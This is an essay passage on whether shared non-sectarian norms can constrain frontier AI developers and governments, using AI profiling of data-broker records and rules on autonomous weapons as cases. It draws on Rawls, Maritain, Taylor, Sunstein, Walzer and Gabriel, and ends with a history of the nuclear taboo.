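# Whether shared non-sectarian norms can constrain frontier AI developers and states across political lines

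## What a shared non-sectarian norm is and what it would have to do

Norms are standards of conduct that people hold one another to, whether or not the law requires them. In debates about artificial intelligence, the word comes up most often over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A few companies make these models. Governments buy them for office work, intelligence, policing and war, and legislatures have written few rules for the last three. Companies, states, religious bodies and campaigners have proposed their own norms to fill the gap. A rule that only one party or faith could accept would have little influence on anyone else, so much of the debate concerns non-sectarian norms, whose acceptance does not depend on any one religion, philosophy or party. It remains an open question whether such norms can be definite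 enough for people to judge a particular use of AI by them, and strong enough to stop it.

### One use and three judges

Suppose a security agency buys phone location records, browsing histories and credit files from data brokers, firms that collect such data from apps and websites. The agency gives the records to an AI model and asks it to profile every adult in a city and score how closely each one should be watched.

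Most of what continuous mass surveillance requires already exists. American agencies buy location data in bulk without a warrant, according to KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026). *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant* (Ruiz, 2026) describes profiles on sale that combine utility bills, car registrations, credit information and past addresses. According to Ruiz, investigators used to search a large dataset for a particular case, but with AI they can now monitor everyone in it continuously.

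People with different commitments can object to the agency doing this for different reasons. A conservative who distrusts central government can object that officials would need a warrant to seize these records and should not avoid that requirement by buying them. A socialist may care less about the constitutional point than about who ends up with a high score (strikers, migrants, tenants' organisers) and about the private firms that profit from the trade. A religious believer may hold that each person is God's creature, whose conscience is no official's business, and may also worry that phone records show who goes to which mosque or church. Penlink, which sells a phone-tracking program to the US immigration service, told reporters that its data vendors filter out religious institutions, hospitals and schools.

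None of the three has to say no, though, because people who share a creed can weigh its reasons differently. Senator Tom Cotton, a conservative Republican, told a hearing in March 2026 that if anyone else can buy the data, and it helps the FBI find a child molester or a cartel leader, he would hope the Bureau is using it, according to FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’ used by FBI*. A socialist who wants the state to catch tax evaders might welcome financial profiles. A believer might put protecting a trafficked child ahead of everyone's privacy.

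### Norms, laws, preferences and predictions

The standard definition of a norm in political science is "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity", quoted in Finnemore's *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017). Because the expectation is collective, nobody can create a norm by announcing one. Finnemore notes that the US government spoke out against hacking for commercial secrets, but a norm began to take shape only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. The word "proper" is equally important. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, call this sense of obligation "oughtness" and recognise a breach by the disapproval it provokes.

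A law has a state's courts and police behind it, and it can be stricter or looser than the norm on the same conduct. Copyright law forbids file sharing that many people see nothing wrong with. Bulk purchase of location data is closer to the reverse case. Many people think it is wrong, but American courts have not ruled on it, and the FBI's director maintains that the Bureau's purchases of commercial data comply with the Constitution.

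A preference is only something a person wants, so if the agency's plan merely displeases the socialist, the agency owes no explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out a theory on which accountability distinguishes norms from preferences, because where a norm exists, others have the standing to praise and blame.

Predictions are easy to mistake for norms because people use the word "expect" for both. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. A prediction that intelligence agencies will buy whatever is on sale may be correct, but it doesn't establish a norm. On Bicchieri's account, people conform to a social norm because they hold both kinds of expectation. An AI company may think a surveillance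 contract is wrong and know that its competitors agree, but still expect one of them to sign it. It would then lack the empirical expectation needed to support a norm against signing.

### Why wide agreement and definite rules pull apart

A norm is non-sectarian if people can accept it without holding beliefs peculiar to one creed. It need not be secular, since a bishop may defend it from scripture as long as an atheist can accept it for other reasons. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, offers human rights as the model. Some people support them because they hold human life sacred, others because they see a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have a good record of promoting welfare. The political philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

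A norm is general to the extent that its wording covers many actors and situations without addressing any of them in detail. It is substantive to the extent that two people who accept it and know the same facts will reach the same verdict on a use of AI they would otherwise have argued about.

The statement "AI should respect human dignity" is so general that conservatives, socialists and religious believers can all endorse it. A law enforcement agency can endorse it too, and its lawyer can argue that catching murderers also serves dignity. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents in which Jobin and colleagues found convergence on five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy) but real divergence over what the principles meant and whom they covered. He also cites Brent Mittelstadt's complaint that terms such as "human dignity" are "not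 specific enough to be action-guiding". Finnemore would call such a statement a principle, not a norm, until it assigns particular duties to particular actors. She thinks the vagueness is part of the appeal, since it allows "some fudging about behavioral obligations".

Even vague wording does not guarantee agreement. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) reports that at a 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI, roughly 30 government delegations declined to endorse a text calling for AI applications to be "ethical and human centric".

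By contrast, the agency's plan clearly breaks the rule "no AI profiling from purchased location data", and the agency cannot change that by appealing to murderers. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, published by a researcher who had left Google DeepMind, develops a similar rule in detail. It is a draft that AI companies could adopt for their dealings with governments. Its second standard bars a company's AI from turning bulk data into individual profiles or risk scores of people whom investigators have not already singled out based on facts specific to them. The draft defines "bulk data" to include anything bought from a broker and "acquisition" to cover any route by which data reaches the AI, so that an agency cannot avoid the rule by calling its purchases something other than collection. Analysis of an individual needs a judge's approval if the person is on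 US soil, or is a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere.

Each of those clauses closes a gap but also gives someone a reason to refuse. A nationalist may object to protecting non-citizens inside the country, while someone who believes in equal human worth may object to the looser terms for foreigners abroad. The drafter expected objections and included less important provisions to give up in negotiation.

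Congress has tried a milder rule. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have made federal agencies get a court order before buying Americans' data. It passed by 219 to 199, with 96 Democrats and 123 Republicans in favour, according to Common Dreams' *Amid Spying Fight, House Passes Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*. Its supporters had failed to get the measure into that year's renewal of Section 702, the main statute for surveillance of foreigners' communications, according to Washington Examiner's *House ends FISA saga*. They tried again in 2026. Section 702 then lapsed, and in August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* was still urging Congress to deal with the loopholes.

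The definite rule did lose assent, as one would expect, but not along party or creedal lines. Warren Davidson, the Republican who sponsored the 2024 bill, said of the 2026 attempt that the issue "really doesn't break on party lines". He and the conservative senator Mike Lee worked with two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Zoe Lofgren, while the White House and the Republican Speaker wanted renewal without changes, and some Democrats agreed with them to keep the law from lapsing. Common Dreams' *Rights and Tech Coalition Calls On Congress to End Warrantless Mass Surveillance* reports that a coalition of 133 groups cited a poll in which 80% of Americans wanted a warrant requirement for such purchases. Advocates chose that poll, and it is easier to support warrants in general than a specific statute. Still, a non-sectarian and fairly specific norm with public support can fail because people in both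 parties value the power it would take away.

### Justified, accepted, obeyed

Whether a norm is justified, whether people accept it, and whether it changes what anyone does are separate questions, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. The 80% figure in the poll is evidence about whether people accept the warrant rule. That level of support does not make the rule right, and it did not stop any purchases.

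Slavery is a clear example of a norm that was accepted without being justified. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slaveholders and many others believed slavery was appropriate, and that it could not have existed without that belief. People don't see the norms they promote as bad, so their sincerity doesn't show that a norm is justified.

Acceptance is also hard to observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. People can keep enforcing or fearing a standard that hardly anyone privately holds.

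An actor can recognise a norm and still break it. Finnemore and Sikkink took the United States' explanation of why it had to keep landmines in South Korea as evidence of a norm against mines, since without one there would have been nothing to explain. Penlink's remark about filtering out places of worship is a small piece of evidence of the same kind. A norm can also shape conduct that doesn't look like compliance. In a study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starving Ik hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share a kill. The rule of reciprocity they were avoiding still influenced them. American agencies that may not collect citizens' data in bulk do something similar when they buy it instead, though the rule they are avoiding is a 2015 statute rather than a custom.

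### What can hold an actor to a norm

Some officials and engineers follow a norm because they believe in it and would be ashamed to break it. States and firms also conform to norms they dislike, according to Finnemore, to keep their standing in a group. A contract can make the norm a condition of service, and GovInsider's *What the Anthropic–Pentagon standoff means for the rest of us* argues that, without a treaty, contracts with AI firms, procurement and military doctrine are already setting the working rules. Staff can refuse the work or resign, and customers can buy elsewhere. Courts can order a party to stop, but Fried's essay for the Hudson Institute recounts how two courts pointed in opposite directions in March and April 2026 over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Rivals can hold back as long as each sees the other doing the same and could retaliate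 if it stopped.

All of these except conviction need someone to notice the breach and be able to act on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) makes this point about companies' "red lines", which "function primarily as signaling" without enforceable technical and contractual safeguards.

Whether a norm constrains behavior in a given case depends on what it forbids, who can accept it, who interprets it, what consequences follow a breach, and who gains from bending it. The profiling rule shows how much the last three matter.

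The party that a norm restrains often gets to interpret it. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that its staff could search Americans' phone locations only with the approval of its own general counsel, oversight office and senior leadership, and that they had received permission five times in two and a half years (Biometric Update, *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*). The small number may reflect real restraint, but no judge was involved in the approvals. The draft framework for AI companies moves interpretation to the supplier, where a review body of seven (four from the research division, two from the public-sector business and one independent expert) would examine contracts.

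The penalty for a breach under that framework is modest. The review body cannot block a contract, and if a chief executive overrides its finding, the override is counted in a yearly report to the company's AI staff. The drafter accepted this limit to get a company to adopt the framework at all. The penalty relies almost wholly on reputation among employees.

Bending the rule brings larger and more obvious gains, with intelligence for the agency and revenue for the broker and the AI company. Invoking a norm can also bring gains. A company can advertise its scruples to win customers, and a politician can take up a principle when it embarrasses a rival. This is instrumentalisation, the use of a norm to serve the power or reputation of whoever invokes it, against the norm's purpose. It is a reason to check whether the same party keeps to the norm when doing so is against its interests, but it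 does not show that the norm is mistaken.

### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Because there are few suppliers, a handful of usage policies (a provider's terms on what customers may not do with its AI) can bind a great many users, and if every supplier refused the same request, a government would have no other supplier to turn to. Having so few suppliers also makes each defection valuable. According to reporting cited by the coalition of 133 groups, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, and appeared already to have one agreement that could permit any use the government considers lawful.

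Unlike landmines, the products are also general-purpose, so a model that sorts invoices can also be used to profile citizens. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. A supplier that wants to allow invoice sorting but forbid profiling has to monitor what the customer does or remove the capability. The draft framework calls for monitoring wherever profiling or targeting is involved. It allows air-gapped use, on computers cut off from outside networks, only for other work and only with models altered so thoroughly that restoring the missing abilities would not be worthwhile. These conditions are hard to meet with a general-purpose model.

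Secrecy makes all of this harder to check. The US intelligence agencies did not publish their first report on the commercial data they buy until September 2026, and Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, is still calling on federal police agencies to disclose their purchases. After the FBI's director testified that the Bureau buys commercially available information, a spokesperson told FedScoop that the director had not said it buys Americans' location data. The companies are not much more open. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, a researcher who used to give feedback on such policies, calls their public descriptions of permitted military uses "vague by design". A citizen with a high score in the imagined city would probably never learn of it, and a company whose model ran on an air-gapped network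 would have to rely on the agency's account of what the model was doing.

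## How such norms are justified to people who disagree about fundamentals

A conservative, a socialist and a religious believer can all reject the profiling of a city's residents for different reasons. If their agreement is a coincidence, none of them has much reason to expect the others' support next time. Political philosophers have long asked when this kind of agreement justifies a norm. Most of them were thinking about constitutions and human rights, and a smaller group has since applied their answers to AI.

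### Agreement that outlasts a change of power

People who are free to think and worship as they like come to hold different comprehensive doctrines, Rawls's term for full religious, philosophical or moral views of how to live. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) treats this diversity as permanent, because only oppressive use of state power could keep everyone agreed on one doctrine. He argues that Kant's ideal of autonomy and Mill's ideal of individuality, though secular, cannot serve as the public basis of a state any more than a religious doctrine can, since many citizens share neither.

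Rawls proposes a "political conception of justice" that covers only a society's main institutions and presupposes no wider doctrine. It draws on ideas already familiar in a democracy's public culture, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. Citizens can then ask whether their own doctrines support it. In Rawls's model case, a religious believer accepts the basic liberties because her account of faith leads to toleration, and a follower of Kant or Mill derives the same liberties from a liberal philosophy of life. A third person starts from no wider doctrine and thinks these political values normally outweigh whatever opposes them. Rawls compares the shared principles to theorems that can be derived from different premises.

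This kind of agreement differs from a truce, or *modus vivendi*, which the parties keep only while they would gain nothing by breaking it. Rawls's example is that sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants both believed a ruler should repress heresy, so toleration between them would have ended once either side grew strong enough. He therefore asks whether each party would still keep the agreement if it became dominant. A politician fails this test if they support a warrant rule for purchased data only while the other party runs the FBI.

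Rawls didn't think an overlapping consensus was always available. He had doubts about utilitarians in particular, because someone who wants to maximise total welfare can't guarantee that restricting a few people's liberties will never be the best way to do it.

### Reasons that officials owe to citizens

Rawls held that an agreement on principles is "not an effective agreement at all" without common rules for weighing evidence and deciding what the principles require. He would limit arguments about how to apply them to common sense and uncontroversial science. This is part of what he calls public reason, the practice of justifying the use of power only by reasons that other citizens could accept.

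In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) sets out a test he calls the "criterion of reciprocity". Those who propose terms of cooperation must think it at least reasonable for others, as free and equal citizens, to accept those terms without being dominated or manipulated. His example is Michael Servetus, burned for heresy in Calvin's Geneva. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could reasonably expect him to accept it.

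The duty is fairly narrow. It applies to judges, officials and candidates for office when they argue about constitutional essentials and basic justice, and ordinary citizens meet it by holding those people to it. It is a moral duty rather than a legal one, because enforcing it by law would violate free speech. Churches, universities and the press can argue however they like, and officials may give religious reasons as long as they also give public ones in due course. Rawls treats secular philosophies the same way as religions, so he counts an appeal to a whole secular philosophy of life as no more public than an appeal to scripture.

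By Rawls's definitions, an AI company is part of the background culture, along with churches and clubs, and doesn't owe anyone public reasons for its usage policy. A defence ministry does owe them when basic rights are at stake.

### Peoples that are not liberal

Public reason presupposes a constitutional democracy, but a norm on military AI has to reach states that are not democracies. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1993) extends his theory to them with the "original position", a thought experiment in which representatives choose principles without knowing whose particular interests they serve. Here they represent whole peoples. Liberal democratic peoples agree on principles first, and Rawls argues that "decent hierarchical peoples" would then adopt the same ones. These societies lack equal political rights but live in peace with others, consult their members and respect basic human rights.

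The resulting principles protect the sovereignty of any people that honours a short list of rights, including the right to life and freedom from slavery. They also restrict the conduct of war, and a rule on autonomous weapons would fit among these restrictions. A hierarchical people could accept such a rule without adopting a liberal view of the individual.

Critics have attacked this scheme from opposite directions. In his 1999 book, Rawls imagined Kazanistan, an Islamic people that tolerates other faiths but reserves high office for Muslims. In *From Utopia to Kazanistan*, Tasioulas (2002) argues that the list of rights is too short and calls the idea that we can hope for nothing better a "council of despair". *The Incoherence between Rawls’s Theories of Justice* objects that Rawls includes only well-ordered peoples in the original position and so denies equal respect to everyone else.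 The second objection matters more for weapons, because some of the states that might build them would probably not count as decent. A norm justified only among decent peoples gives those states no reason of their own to keep it, so Rawls's theory leaves room for little more than a truce with them.

### Agreeing on the norm and not on the reasons

In 1947 UNESCO asked philosophers from many countries what human rights rest on. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wrote the introduction to the published answers, recounted that someone at an earlier meeting was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The participants replied that they agreed, provided nobody asked them why. Maritain believed that natural law was the true justification of those rights, but he thought people could reach the same practical conclusions from opposed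 theories. In *Man and the State* (1951), he wrote that liberals, communists and Christians like himself might draw up nearly identical lists but apply them quite differently, because each camp would rank the rights by a different supreme value.

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor separates a norm from its legal form and from the philosophy behind it, so a society can share a norm against torture without adopting the Western language of individual legal rights. He discusses Thai Buddhist reformers who came to support democracy and human rights through the principles of non-violence and each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment. Taylor was less willing than Maritain's delegates to leave the reasons unspoken. He thought that people who find each other's reasons strange or contemptible will quarrel once the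 norm needs revising, so agreement on norms should lead to an effort to understand the reasons.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same pattern in courts. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes judges who agree that one side should win, and on a modest reason for it, even though one is a Kantian and another a utilitarian. They argue only at the lowest level of abstraction that settles the case. Rawls hoped people would agree on abstract principles, whereas Sunstein's judges agree on particulars and would disagree if they tried to explain them fully. Sunstein also recognised the reverse pattern, in which the drafters of a constitution agree on a word such as "equality" and leave later generations to argue over its meaning. "AI should respect human dignity" is an agreement of the drafters' kind, while the ban on profiling from purchased location data is closer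 to the kind judges reach.

Michael Walzer's *Thick and Thin* (1994) opens with a news report from Prague in 1989, in which marchers carried signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". Viewers abroad understood at once that the marchers wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests, though they might have disagreed with them about how a just health service should ration care. Walzer concludes that each society's morality is "thick", bound up with its own history and language, and that a "thin" common morality appears when outsiders recognise a wrong. He denies that the thick moralities grew from the thin one, which consists mostly of prohibitions on acts such as murder, torture and tyranny. If Walzer is right, bans on particular acts will be more widely accepted as AI norms than a general account of good AI.

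### From constitutions to AI

Gabriel applied Rawls's problem to AI. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they could not convince everyone of it by evidence and reason alone, so building it into powerful systems would impose it on people. He therefore considers three possible ways to choose principles fairly.

One approach is to base the norms on human rights, treated as a global overlapping consensus. Each country's own principles of justice would be easier to apply, but some countries' principles permit oppression, and AI, like the internet, is hard to divide along borders. Philosophers have found support for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. But Gabriel argues that the rights nearly everyone endorses, such as those against violence, leave most design choices open, while rights to goods such as health care would guide designers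 more fully but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so applying them to software takes further argument. Gabriel draws partly on Henry Shue, who held that rights protect people against the "standard threats" of their time. If AI creates a new standard threat, people may be owed new protection against it.

Another approach is to consider which norms people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own beliefs or social position. Gabriel expects they would choose safety and ban actions that benefit nobody. He suggests, more tentatively, that they would also want opportunities for human control, and perhaps priority for the worst-off.

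The remaining approach, social choice, combines people's actual views. Mathematical results going back to Kenneth Arrow show that any rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates at least one very mild condition of reasonableness. Gabriel has more hope for voting and public discussion, which can show that people have endorsed a principle. That endorsement makes the principle binding in a way that a good argument alone does not.

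In 2020 he thought it premature to speak of a consensus on AI. Companies had written the largest share of the published ethics codes, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented among the authors.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on a paper he wrote with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argues that developers should align AI with whatever principles fair processes produce. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) takes fair deliberation among all the parties as its ideal and, because resources are limited, proposes workable ways to approximate the results. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses public reason to evaluate AI "constitutions", the written principles that developers train models to follow. On its reading of Rawls, a justifiable constitution must be acceptable to everyone over whom it holds authority.

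Some doubt that current methods can meet such a standard. In MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourced moral judgements, training on human feedback and written constitutions, and conclude that none of these gives a controversial output political legitimacy when people reasonably disagree. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), Steingrüber and Baum reply that all three are techniques for installing norms in a model and leave open who chooses them.

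Steingrüber and Baum also ask whether a democratic choice is needed at all. Suppose an AI shopping assistant refuses to buy meat. The refusal coerces its owner only if she can't easily buy meat some other way, so a market with several differently aligned assistants might remove the problem without a vote. This is a good argument about consumer software, but it doesn't carry over to weapons and surveillance, where the person harmed by the system's decision, such as an adult with a high score in the imagined city, is not its customer and can't switch to another provider.

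It is also unclear whether companies can remain in Rawls's background culture. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems must meet a standard of public justification when they become part of a society's basic institutions. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) addresses private firms that exercise public authority nobody recognisably gave them, and points out that even a perfectly benevolent AI could provoke a crisis of legitimacy.

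Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of COMPAS, a risk score that gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over who stayed in jail before trial. They argue that new power of this kind needs its own justification, which public acceptance can't provide, partly because people stop questioning systems they deal with every day. They expect public reason to leave many questions about automated decisions unanswered and are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. That standard is awkward for a company whether or not it imposes limits on a government, since voters chose neither policy.

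### Four routes to one rule about killing

People can derive the rule that no machine may kill a person without human judgement from at least four starting points. The rule would forbid using autonomous weapons against people. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention.

The argument from human dignity holds that to kill a person rightly, someone must recognise that a human life is at stake and judge that the reasons for ending it are sufficient. A machine that matches sensor readings to a target profile doesn't recognise this, so killing someone this way wrongs them, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person. Kantians and believers who hold that each person bears God's image can both accept this argument. The papal encyclical on AI offers a related argument from conscience. An obvious objection is that a gunner who fires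 artillery at a map reference doesn't see his victims either. Defenders can answer that someone judged that particular attack before the gun was fired. Their view therefore requires a human judgement about the specific target, made close in time to the killing.

The laws of war work partly by holding particular people responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for her troops' crimes if she knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. An autonomous weapon cannot be put on trial, and its commander may not be liable if she could not have foreseen its choice of target, so a wrongful killing could leave nobody criminally liable. To prevent that, a person must make the decision. An officer can accept this argument out of professional honour, and a utilitarian can accept it because punishment deters. The argument requires an identifiable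 person with enough information to be blamed fairly, but she need not look at each target.

Suppose two rivals deploy automated weapons along a disputed border, each programmed to return fire within a second. A stray shot could become a battle before either government knew about it. Requiring a person to approve the use of force slows the exchange enough for someone to telephone the other side. A government with no interest in its enemies' dignity can still accept this requirement because it doesn't want an accidental war. In Rawls's terms, it would be keeping a truce. This reason applies to clashes between armed states, but not, for example, to the shooting of a smuggler by an automated gun or an attack on a rebel group with no such weapons.

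The argument from unreliability is that current AI systems misidentify things in ways their makers can't predict, and nearly every moral view condemns killing bystanders by mistake. A person should therefore check the machine's choice for as long as doing so prevents mistakes. Anthropic has used an argument of this kind against fully autonomous weapons. It depends the least on people's deeper beliefs, so it is the easiest of the four to agree on.

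A government minister could defend the last three arguments in public reason without changing them. She would have to translate the religious version of the dignity argument, perhaps into the claim that citizens who send soldiers to kill owe the victims a decision made by someone who can be held accountable for it.

### If machines become more accurate than soldiers

Suppose, to use invented figures, that soldiers who select their own targets hit the wrong person in 60 of every 1,000 attacks and that machines do so in 20. The argument from unreliability would then support handing target selection from soldiers to machines, which would hit the wrong person 40 fewer times.

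It may still support a human veto. The relevant comparison is then between a machine acting alone and one that somebody can stop. A reviewer who catches five of the 20 mistakes is useful, since she can cancel attacks but not order new ones. She is much less useful if the machine is right so often that she approves everything, or if the delay lets an enemy kill others. This route depends entirely on measurements that tests may not settle, because an enemy will try to deceive the machine and every copy of it may share the same flaw. "More accurate" also most naturally refers to identifying targets. Deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain takes a further judgement, and there is no agreed set of correct answers for scoring it.

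A weaker form of the argument from command responsibility still holds. Better accuracy does not settle who should answer in court for the 20. A legislature could, however, make whoever orders the deployment liable for every wrongful death, even those she could not have foreseen. Human judgement would then be needed only in the decision to deploy. People who think punishment requires fault will reject this because it makes the commander a scapegoat.

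The argument from escalation hardly depends on how accurate the machines are. Each side's machines could correctly identify the other's as hostile and hit them, and the two governments would still be in a war that neither chose.

The dignity argument also still holds, but it is now harder to defend. If the rule keeps soldiers selecting the targets, its defender has to justify it to the families of 40 people whom a machine would have spared. Utilitarians will abandon the rule at this point, as Rawls's doubts about them suggest. Believers may disagree among themselves, since each of the 40 also bears God's image. Some defenders will keep the rule despite the deaths, just as some people refuse to torture a prisoner even to save lives. Others may decide that dignity requires only serious human judgement when an operation is planned, which is close to the commander's position.

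Gabriel's veil of ignorance doesn't justify the original rule requiring a human decision. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be a soldier or a villager has good reason to choose whichever arrangement kills fewer people by mistake. She would insist on a human decision only if she valued human control for its own sake, and Gabriel only tentatively suggests that people behind the veil would.

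So people who endorse the same norm for different reasons may be committed to different rules later. Rawls's test is whether a party would keep to a norm after gaining power. For norms about technology, a further test is whether the party would keep to them after the machines improved. A narrower rule does better on that test. It would require that an identifiable person decide where, when and against what kind of target a weapon may act, and be able to stop it. The commander's argument and the argument from escalation both support this rule, and so does the argument from unreliability, as long as the veto prevents mistakes. Someone who thinks dignity requires a judgement about each victim will find it too weak.

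### Objections and replies

Rawls calls citizens reasonable when they are prepared to offer others fair terms and to keep them even at some sacrifice. Political liberalism, he says, "does not engage" people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth. Critics reply that a norm acceptable to all reasonable people is then acceptable by definition, because anyone who rejects it is classed as unreasonable. That objection is fair when people use the word that way, but Rawls defines it by willingness to cooperate, so reasonable people can still disagree about autonomous weapons. A general who thinks the rule on machine killing will get his soldiers killed may be reasonable, and he is owed an answer. The people Rawls does exclude keep their rights but can't veto the justification, just as most people would deny Calvin a veto over religious liberty.

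In *Is Public Justification Self-Defeating?* (2002), the philosopher Steven Wall argues that if political power is legitimate only when every reasonable person could accept its justification, then every reasonable person should also be able to accept that principle. Many apparently reasonable people, Wall among them, reject it. David Enoch adds in *Against Public Reason* (2015) that a defender of public reason acts on her own moral convictions just as her opponents do, and that appealing to what idealised versions of those opponents would accept does not change this.

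Some defenders reply that the principle doesn't have to pass the test because it is a standard for judging laws and coerces nobody. That helps only a little, because judges who applied it would disregard some citizens' arguments. David Estlund proposes making acceptance of the principle part of what "reasonable" means and asserting that the principle is true. This is consistent, but it gives up neutrality about moral truth and revives the complaint about definitions. Steingrüber and Baum find a similar problem in democratic procedures, which assume, before anyone votes, that people are equal. They suggest that we may be more certain of some moral claims, such as that coercion needs a justification, than of others.

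The objection seems to succeed against public reason as a complete theory of legitimacy. It is much weaker against Maritain and Sunstein, who never claimed that a norm is valid because everyone can accept it. People who each have a good reason to reject killing by machines can act together without agreeing on what makes a norm valid.

The objection that people who agree on a norm will disagree when they apply it is harder to dismiss, since this is what happened with the rule on killing. Steingrüber and Baum worry that whatever the affected people can agree on will be a "lowest common normative denominator", too weak to regulate anything. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, attribute part of the problem to storing values as plain text without a structure that supports reasoning. They argue that slogans can capture such text and that vague principles fail in new contexts.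 This counts against Maritain's delegates, because people who never ask why they agree have little to guide them in a new case. One remedy is to agree on a procedure. Parties to a contract often disagree about its meaning and still obey a court's reading of it. Another remedy, suggested by Sunstein's judges, is to begin with cases everyone condemns and extend the rule by analogy. Both remedies require an interpreter whom the parties trust.

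Critics also charge that human rights are a Western doctrine. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The drafters did include Peng Chun Chang of China, Charles Malik of Lebanon and Hansa Mehta of India, but a few drafters can't consent on behalf of a continent. Taylor gives a stronger answer, which is that a norm's place of origin doesn't determine who can have reasons to hold it. The Thai reformers, for example, had reasons of their own. The charge still has force where a few countries write the detailed rules for everyone, as Gabriel's remarks on the early AI codes suggest. It has less force against the rule on machine killing, which places the greatest demands on the countries with the most advanced weapons.

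The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to the search for consensus itself. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argues that every consensus expresses some distribution of power and excludes somebody. She says that a liberal who presents the line between reasonable and unreasonable views as a moral one is hiding a political decision. The rule on machine killing, for example, looks neutral but favours countries with large armies over a small country that has plenty of drones and few soldiers.

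Mouffe would keep common rules, but she wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries instead of enemies, sharing a commitment to liberty and equality while fighting over what those words mean. That is itself a thin consensus, and it excludes people who reject it. Her criticism therefore works best as a demand that losers and dissenters stay in view. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that draws on the later Rawls, similarly calls for conflicts of value to remain visible in deliberation. In *Artificial Persons*, a paper on whether AI systems could be persons, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) warn against giving up political liberalism just when its "measured response to deep disagreement" is most needed. Mouffe's demand and political liberalism are compatible in practice. If the small country asks for an exemption, the others can offer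 it protection in return for its restraint, or show that its drones would endanger its neighbours. If they merely call the request unreasonable, they are doing what Mouffe describes.

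## Earlier weapons norms and what they stopped states from doing

For more than a century, states have agreed to give up particular weapons, and some of those agreements have held through major wars. The reasons they held are less clear. A government may leave a weapon unused because it thinks using it would be wrong, or because others think so and would punish it. But it may also fear retaliation in kind, or have a more effective weapon. The most informative cases are therefore those in which breaking the norm looked both safe and useful.

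### Nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, but Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, points out that fear of retaliation cannot explain restraint towards enemies without nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, nor did Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. A sceptic can explain this restraint by practical reasons, such as a shortage of bombs, a lack of suitable targets or the danger of drawing in a larger power.

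Tannenwald used the records of American decisions to tell these explanations apart. If only practical reasons mattered, the records should show officials arguing about what the bombs could achieve and what the drawbacks of using them would be. If there was a taboo, the records should show some officials calling nuclear use wrong in itself, or treating other people's belief that it was wrong as a reason against it.

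In 1945 hardly anyone in government considered the atomic bomb less legitimate than other weapons. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon. By the Korean War, officials were making both military and political arguments against using it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the stockpile was small, that Korea offered few useful targets, and that a disappointing result would weaken deterrence elsewhere. A State Department official added that even if atomic bombing achieved only what conventional bombing could, its effect on world opinion would be vastly different.

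In 1965, during the Vietnam War, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described to State Department planners hypothetical weapons that used a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives. One would have had only conventional effects on its target, and in another design the nuclear explosion would have taken place in the United States. The planners opposed them all, so they must have been objecting to the nuclear explosion itself or to the reaction it would provoke, rather than to the effects on the target.

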